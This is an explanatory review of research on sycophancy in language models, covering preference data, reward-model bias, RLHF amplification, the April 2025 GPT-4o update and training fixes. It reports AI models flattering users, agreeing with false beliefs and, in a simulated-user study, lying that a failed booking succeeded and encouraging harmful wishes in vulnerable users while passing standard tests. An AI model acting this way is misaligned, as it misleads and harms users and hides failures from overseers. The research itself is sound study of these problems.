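The feedback test is less conclusive because GPT-4 judged only whether each comment was more positive than the one given on the same text without a hint from the user. A gentler tone could raise that measure even if the assessment stayed the same.

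All five assistants had been through several stages of training, so their behavior does not show which stage was responsible. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at the human choices.

### What labellers reward

The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature influenced the labeller's choice:

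P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Labellers had a modest preference for answers that agreed with the user's beliefs. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors of which answer they chose, though not always the best, and no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

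This analysis has two weaknesses. An answer can match a user's belief because the belief is true, so the feature covers more than sycophancy. Agreeable answers may also have had some other appealing quality that was not among the 23 features.

A second experiment avoided the first problem by using 266 common misconceptions. The user stated each false belief and asked for a comment. Claude 2's reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a short correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The large difference between the two kinds of correction suggests that much of the 95% arose because the reward model gives fuller answers higher scores.

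People also usually preferred the helpful corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. They were judging replies to someone else's false belief, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. Their errors look more like the July example from earlier, in which labellers choose a convincing wrong answer because they cannot tell it is wrong.

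The researchers made the experiment deliberately difficult by generating 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and using a reward model to pick the most appealing. The results show what can happen when a capable model argues for a falsehood, but they don't show how often labellers face such a choice.

### What changed as optimisation went on

If the reward model favours agreement, optimising more strongly against it should produce more sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the reward model for Claude 2, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, a method called best-of-n sampling, and they measured sycophancy in Claude 2 at several points during its RL stage.

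Biased feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes increased during the RL stage, but the team reports no such increase in biased answers. With best-of-n sampling, biased answers and repeated mistakes both became less common. Both methods used the same reward model, but their starting models and optimisation prompts differed, and either difference could explain why repeated mistakes rose with one method and fell with the other. The team did not include the "Are you sure?" test in this part of the study.

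Comparing two sets of scores from the Claude 2 reward model gives clearer evidence of a bias. For one set, the researchers began each conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n sampling with these scores consistently gave less sycophantic answers than sampling with the ordinary scores. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model chose from sets of 4,096 answers written by a model told to be sycophantic, and about 75% of the answers it chose were still sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth would have chosen sycophantic answers about 25% of the time, because some sets contained no truthful answer.

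Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its RL stage, so Sharma and colleagues accept that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during RL, but Claude 2's did not. This is a convincing argument that RLHF failed to correct the behavior, but that is a weaker claim than saying RLHF caused it.

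### Following open models through training

Two papers from 2026 measure sycophancy after each stage of training, using models whose developers released the intermediate versions. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families, mostly on questions with four options. They separated two quantities that a simple count of changed answers mixes together. The lead is how strongly the model prefers its own answer a to the suggested answer x before the user says anything:

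lead = log p(a) − log p(x)

The push is the amount by which a suggestion in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", reduces that lead. The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and the answer the user suggests 25%. The right answer's lead, measured as the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, is log 2 = 0.69. After further training, the probabilities are 80% and 10%, so the lead is log 8 = 2.08. If the user's suggestion reduces the lead by 1.5 in both models, the pretrained model switches to the suggested answer, but the further-trained model still gives the right one.

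In the real models, post-training (all the stages after pretraining) similarly made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. Post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often in this test, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much. Before post-training, all the models already responded more to a professor's opinion than to that of a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons, a pretrained model and its released version ranked two suggestions in the same order.

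Part of the shift toward the suggested answer came from mentioning it, rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B. Studies without this control may overstate how much pretrained models defer to users.

The result was different in conversation, when the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative. Pretrained models gave up no more than 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of certainty. Post-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of. When the user instead suggested a wrong answer, post-trained models adopted it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

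Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving in to an objection comes from post-training. They argue that earlier studies disagreed because they measured different behaviors. This explains part of the dispute, but not why nostalgebraist found almost no deference to claims in the prompt when testing pretrained models.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three existing benchmarks on SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. In SycEval, the user disputes answers to mathematics and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The second benchmark consists of Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, and the third is ELEPHANT. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

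| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
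| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increases were on the ELEPHANT benchmark after supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most in its last stage, which used verifiable rewards, so sycophancy can increase even when the reward does not come from human preferences.

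The ELEPHANT score counts emotional support and a lack of direct guidance as sycophancy, and both rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning. Some of that increase may be the considerate manner that developers want in an assistant. Uncritical acceptance of the user's framing, which fits the definition of sycophancy better, was already common in the pretrained models.

On SycEval, the pretrained models did worst, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that such models keep their answers. However, SycEval's rebuttals include arguments and citations, which could reasonably count as evidence, while Yao and colleagues' are bare objections. Pretrained models also produced more malformed text, which makes their free-form answers harder to grade. In both papers, Tülu 3 gave in less often after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning.

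Yang and colleagues have a good case against blaming preference training alone, at least for small open models. Their evidence applies less directly to RLHF in the strict sense, because the preference stages used DPO and a related method, APO, without reinforcement learning against a reward model. Much of the supervised data also came from larger commercial models that had already had preference training, so human feedback may have influenced the small models before their own preference stage. The team also measured how closely the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data matched a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred answers matched it more closely, which is consistent with the bias that Sharma and colleagues found in human choices.

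### Agreement in personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined advice about people's own behavior and found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

This figure is probably a difference in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) break down a similar result into two sets of prompts in a preprint with the same title. In the first set, requests for general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 47 higher. The second set contained posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, limited to cases where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models cleared the poster 51% of the time, compared with 0% for the community. The two differences, 47 and 51, average 49. If these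 are percentage points, the models endorsed about 86% of actions in the general advice set, more than twice the human rate.

According to the university's account of the study (Stanford, 2026), the models also endorsed 47% of actions in a third set of harmful, deceitful or illegal conduct. All these rates leave out answers that neither affirmed nor criticised the action. For general advice, a typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of 3,027 requests. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and may be blunter than a friend's would be.

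The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, participants read about a conflict and imagined that they were the person asking for advice. In another, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each participant received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers. The preprint gives these differences between the two groups:

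| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right, on a 7-point scale | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, on a 7-point scale | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The published study has three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports the same pattern after a single interaction. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that delivering the same content more neutrally made no difference. This supports the distinction between politeness and sycophancy, because the effect came from the answer's judgement, not its tone. Telling participants that the answer came from an AI did not reduce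 the effect either, according to The Decoder.

The experiments measured only what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. They show that people give higher ratings to answers that take their side, but they are not direct evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy, because they did not train any models. The preference matters most when the ratings come from users, as some did for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, because a contractor who compares answers to a stranger's question has less reason to prefer flattery.

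### Measurements from 2026

*Pander Score* (2026), the most recent comparison of leading commercial models, measures how much the confidence a model expresses in a claim changes with the stance implied by the user's prompt. A score of zero means the user's stance has no effect. Among the flagship models of the 18 tested, scores for ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Chat models can therefore be trained without becoming highly sycophantic.

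When the prompt was an instruction, such as a request to write something that takes a claim for granted, all of the same models became much more likely to go along with claims they would dispute in conversation. How much of this is sycophancy is debatable, since a user who asks for a persuasive essay has not asked for the model's opinion. The test also covers only single exchanges, so a score near zero does not show that a model would keep its answer if the user repeatedly objected.

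Older open models still often agree with the user on Perez and colleagues' questions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 27B chose the user's side on 59.7% of the philosophy questions and Qwen 3 32B on 84%. Gemma also had a 93% bias toward the first option, so the researchers showed every question in both orders. Otherwise, the result would have depended largely on where the sycophantic answer appeared.

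Other details of a test can matter as much. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" It also cites work in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when users phrased their views as questions instead of assertions. SycEval's rebuttals get stronger as the conversation goes on, so its results cannot separate the effect of a rebuttal's strength from the effect of its position in the conversation. Most of these tests also rely on a language model to decide which answers are sycophantic, and Batzner and colleagues found that researchers had not checked whether people judge the same answers to be sycophantic.

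## How optimising for approval can amplify agreement

During preference training, open models became more sycophantic on some tests and less sycophantic on others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when to expect each result. They argue that labellers favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the RL stage then makes them more probable.

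### From labellers' choices to a gap in reward

Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and every answer either agrees with it or corrects it. The reward gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers exactly and the reward model fits their choices perfectly, then

gap = E[log(P / (1 − P))]

where P is the probability that a labeller prefers a particular agreeing answer to a particular correcting one, and E is the average over all such pairs. If P is always 0.73, the gap is log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1 point.

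Labellers can choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons and still produce a negative gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth wins only 1%. Labellers then prefer the agreeing answer 54% of the time overall. But the gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.1, because the strong preference against a few agreeing answers outweighs the slight preference for the rest. The formula can also fail when no set of scores fits the labellers' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the formula gives +0.32, although the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07.

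The bias they describe favours the user's view, whichever side of a debate the user takes. A reward model could reward agreement both with a user who exaggerates a risk and with one who denies it, so including both sides of each issue in the data would not remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. An agreeing answer may seem kinder, or the labellers may hold the same false belief as the user. If shared beliefs are a major reason, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts. They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it.

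### How strongly people prefer agreement

Sharma and colleagues' regression could not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to do this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to judge, in three public datasets of human choices, whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The model's judgements matched human labels on about 92% of the examples they checked.

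The last three columns show how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
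| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. When one answer agreed more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. These rates correspond to reward gaps of roughly 0.36 and 0.10.

Much of this preference is harmless, because people should prefer an answer that confirms a true claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the idea that annotators generally reward flattery. They add that a reward model could still learn from a dataset full of valid claims to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

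Members of the public vote on answers in Chatbot Arena, and its large figure for invalid claims fits the conjecture about people judging answers to their own prompts. This is weak support, because the collections differ in their prompts, instructions and annotators, and the researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons.

### How training magnifies the gap

The ideal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a weight w = e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL weight, so a β of 3 in their paper is a β of 1/3 here.

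Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The reference model agrees with probability E[A], and the ideal policy agrees with probability E[A · w] / E[w], where the averages are over the reference model's answers. The difference is

change in agreement = Cov(A, w) / E[w]

The covariance, E[A · w] − E[A] · E[w], is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. Since E[w] is always positive, the sign of the covariance alone determines whether agreement rises or falls.

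When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and the formula is approximately

change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) · gap / β

where p is the share of the reference model's answers that agree. This gives a simpler test, the mean-gap condition: light training increases agreement with a false belief if agreeing answers score higher on average.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores exactly one point more than every correcting answer. The odds of agreement then rise by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1, 20 when β is 1/3 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1:

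| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 1/3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 99.6% |

Each row uses the same labels and reward model, so the increase from left to right comes entirely from stronger optimisation. With β at 1, a model that started at 50% ends up agreeing 73% of the time, the same rate at which labellers chose agreement. With smaller values of β, as in the July example, the model agrees more often than labellers chose agreement.

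The increase also depends on how often the model agreed before RL. With β at 1, the model that began at 50% gains 23 percentage points, while the one that began at 1% gains less than 2. A model that confidently rejects a falsehood produces few agreeing answers for mild training to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning changes how often the model agrees before RL, so it can also affect how much sycophancy RL adds.

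The last column shows that this protection disappears under strong optimisation. OpenAI used an even smaller β, 0.02, for InstructGPT. But real runs stop well short of the ideal policy, so the table shows which way the reward pushes a model and doesn't predict how far training will move it.

### When a few answers score very highly

The mean-gap condition applies only to light training. As β falls, the weights of the highest-scoring answers grow much faster than those of the other answers, and a few unusual answers can reverse the direction of the change.

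Suppose half the answers agree with the user, and all of those score 1. Of the correcting answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3, so agreeing answers score 0.97 higher on average. Agreement rises from 50% to 70% when β is 1, as the condition predicts, but falls to 20% when β is 1/3, because the few corrections that score 3 then receive most of the probability.

The reverse, where agreement falls before it rises, is more worrying. If 1% of the agreeing answers score 3, the rest score 0 and all corrections score 1, agreement falls to 30% with β at 1 and rises to 80% with β at 1/3. A developer who tested for sycophancy after a short run would see an improvement that a longer run could reverse.

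Best-of-n sampling has a similar formula:

change in agreement = n · Cov(A, U^(n−1))

where U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. This describes the method exactly, without assuming ideal training. It depends only on how the answers rank, so a gap of a hundredth of a point can have the same effect as a gap of ten points.

If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, the method returns an agreeing answer whenever the sample contains one. A model that agrees 1% of the time will produce at least one agreeing answer in 4% of samples of 4 answers, 15% of samples of 16 and 47% of samples of 64.

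### Measuring the gap in public reward models

To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues reused the suggested-answer and "Are you sure?" prompts from Sharma and colleagues' tests. For each prompt, they instructed a chat model to write 64 answers that supported the user's position and 64 that were accurate and corrected mistakes.

Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of them, and slightly more often when the user had objected to the model's first answer.

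The team then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and used best-of-n sampling with a different chat model, a supervised version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of change, because the answers used to measure the gap came from other models. However, the same reward models measured the gap and selected the answers, so the experiment does not show whether the reward models used in commercial training have similar gaps.

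A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised version. This comparison uses two existing public models, so it gives much less information about the cause than the split by reward gap.

The figure of 30 to 40% may be too high or too low, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions. An answer written to support the user may also be warmer, longer or more confident, and the team did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also contain no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

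*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a related measurement on five public reward models. The user's message ends with "I think the answer is" and a suggested answer, and the paper contrasts one-sentence replies that differ only in the answer they give. The table shows how often reward models that were otherwise right switched to the user's wrong answer:

| Reward model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
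|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |

Shapira and colleagues found similar gaps in all three of their reward models and concluded that using a larger or more sophisticated reward model does not by itself solve the problem. These results suggest that the choice of reward model matters a great deal. Within the Skywork-Qwen family, the larger model gave in less often on every test, but even the best models here gave in on more than a tenth of questions.

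The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these assumptions, and errors from overoptimisation could strengthen or weaken the effect. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase, but they have not trained a model with it.

### Training longer against a biased judge

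Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the effect grows during real reinforcement learning, using an AI judge instead of a reward model trained on human choices. They searched 3,602 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote the grading criteria for each value without any mention of sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness still rewarded answers that validate the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

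The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against each set of criteria and, in separate runs, against criteria that favoured the opposite value. They then measured how often the models endorsed claims that they should have challenged. The difference between the two groups grew throughout training:

| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge favoured the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 points |
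| 250 | +1.07 points |
| 500 | +1.66 points |
| 1,000 | +2.95 points |

At the end of training, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, models trained to express the value agreed inappropriately more often than those trained on its opposite. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

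The steady growth supports the claim that more optimisation against the same reward can increase agreement. The size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary training, because the team chose the values to produce the effect. When they picked 20 values at random, agreement rose for some and fell for others. Neither set of runs used human preferences, so the experiment tests the optimisation step but not the claim about labellers.

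### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, a Thursday and Friday, and by Sunday had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

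OpenAI published its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers.

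Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

The reward gap helps explain how a small change in weighting could have a large effect. Suppose corrections score 0.5 points higher than agreement on the main reward, and agreement scores 1 point higher than corrections on the user-rating reward. If the developer adds the user-rating reward with a weight of 0.4, the combined gap is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, and training reduces agreement. With a weight of 0.6, the gap is +0.1 and training increases agreement. With β at 0.1, an ideal policy that began by agreeing 50% of the time would end at 27% in the first case and 73% in the second. These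 numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights or scores.

Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later put a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question and found more inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models were not retrained between the tests with and without the profile, so a product can become more sycophantic without any change to the reward used to train it.

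Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of model behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

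The A/B test could not have settled the question, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward also encouraged answers that users liked. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this risk in 2019. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B results look good.

The case shows that changes to a commercial model's training can make it noticeably more sycophantic within a single update, and that user approval can hide the problem. It is weaker evidence about RLHF in general. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown. If the company's account is right, the rest of the reward had been limiting sycophancy, which counts against the idea that every learned reward increases it.

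### Training on ratings from users

Paid labellers usually follow written guidelines to judge a stranger's conversation. Users judge answers to their own questions by whatever standard they like, and their ratings cost the developer almost nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained models on such ratings and tested them on real users.

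Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to its answers. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one, most often in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI. Users also tend to send hearts when saying goodbye. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the hearts, then used its predictions as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

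The researchers gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the model with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the model without a heart reward, and the model with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Users usually give hearts to 0.1% of answers, so a 28% rise means about three extra hearts per 10,000 answers.

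The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model learned to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts but didn't help users. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. The heart predictor also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people seldom reward refusals.

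Han and colleagues showed that rewarding a model for positive reactions from real users can change its manner, even when that reward has a fairly small weight, and can make the model somewhat worse at other goals. They did not test whether their models agreed with false claims, so the study does not show that the heart reward increased sycophancy. They recommend using the heart predictor only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

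Simulated users let researchers study more dangerous behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues published one such study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before the GPT-4o update. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, talk to users played by other language models. These users rated its answers, and the researchers trained the model on the best and worst conversations with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. They then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

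Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to earn high ratings in all four settings:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | to encourage the wish |
| Political questions | agreement with the user's views | to agree even with extreme views |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | no mention of the error | to claim that the booking had succeeded |
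| Advice on a risky choice | a user who took the risk and enjoyed it | to leave out the dangers |

The first two results are examples of extreme sycophancy, and the booking result is an example of deception. Training on approval can therefore encourage deception as well as agreement when the rater cannot see what the model did. Similar behavior appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

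In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their character descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This fits the theory, because the ideal policy is determined separately for each prompt, so a minority's ratings can change the answers it receives without changing anyone else's.

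Standard tests often did not detect the problem. The models often scored no worse on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests after training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, their scores did not differ from the original model's. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the models' test scores but did little to prevent the behavior in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Removing conversations that another language model classified as harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

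The main objection is that Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior. They also call their own risky-choice setting unrealistic. They reply that their results matter even if only a small minority of real users rewards such behavior. The 2% experiment supports this reply, but it does not show how many such users exist or whether a company's other rewards would outweigh their ratings.

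They also explain why training on paid labellers' judgements should be less prone to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what wins approval from labellers in general. A user's own messages, by contrast, reveal what that user believes and wants to hear.

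## Reducing agreement with false claims during training

A user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it. Having someone else judge the answer is one way to stop training from rewarding that confirmation.

### Who judges the answers

Shapira and colleagues predict that a model will become more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. Suppose 30% of people hold a misconception. Believers choose an answer that agrees with it over a correction 90% of the time, and everyone else does so 20% of the time. When believers judge answers to their own questions, the reward model scores the agreeing answer log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 points higher than the correction. Independent labellers choose the agreeing answer only 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the time, so the correction scores 0.36 points higher.

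These numbers are invented, and the prediction is a conjecture. The prediction matters most for products that learn from their users' ratings, because InstructGPT already had contractors judge answers to prompts that came mostly from customers. Having someone other than the user rate the answers adds no computation, but the developer has to replace nearly free ratings with paid comparisons.

Independent labellers may still share the user's misconception. Experts would probably share it less often, but at Sarr's prices, 10,000 expert judgements would cost $50,000 to $500,000, compared with $3,000 to $6,700 for ordinary ones. The evidence that expertise would help is indirect. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers did worse on harder misconceptions, but they had no internet access, so letting labellers look things up might give much of the same benefit for less money. Changing the instructions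 is cheaper still. OpenAI could have told InstructGPT's labellers to put truthfulness first, but instructions can have side effects, and InstructGPT's hedged answers may be one.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

Wei and colleagues changed the supervised training data instead. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and the model had to say whether the claim was true. Because the professor could be right or wrong, the examples taught the model to ignore the opinion rather than contradict it.

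The team first removed every claim that the model misjudged when the prompt included no opinion. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the correct answers are effectively random, and training may teach it to agree or disagree at random. Adding this filter changed a 62-billion-parameter model's behavior from erratic to almost perfect.

After training, the models repeated users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7% to 10.0% less often. All but the smallest also rejected false sums almost every time, even when the user endorsed them. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every false sum. General benchmark scores did not fall. However, the team did not test whether the models still accepted correct sums, so the larger models may have learned to reject every sum.

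The extra training took 20 minutes on 64 chips, or about 21 chip-hours, for the smallest model. The largest model, which had 540 billion parameters, took 6 hours on 512 chips, or about 3,072 chip-hours.

Some evidence also supports removing sycophantic examples from the supervised data. Yang and colleagues scored whole training datasets against their internal pattern for sycophancy. In all three of their model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers caution that a high score does not prove that a dataset caused the behavior. Scoring the data takes one forward pass, about a third of the arithmetic needed to train on it once.

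### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

A developer can also leave the data alone and correct the reward. On prompts that contain a false belief, Shapira and colleagues replace the reward model's score with

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, the smallest λ that stops the RL stage from increasing agreement is

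λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If every agreeing answer scores exactly one point more than every correction, λ is 1 for any β, and the penalty cancels that advantage.

When scores vary, the right penalty depends on how strongly the developer optimises. In the earlier example, 1% of agreeing answers score 3, the rest score 0 and every correction scores 1. No penalty is needed when β is 1, but when β is 1/3 the penalty has to be 0.47. A developer who compared only the average scores, 0.03 and 1, would see no reason to add a penalty.

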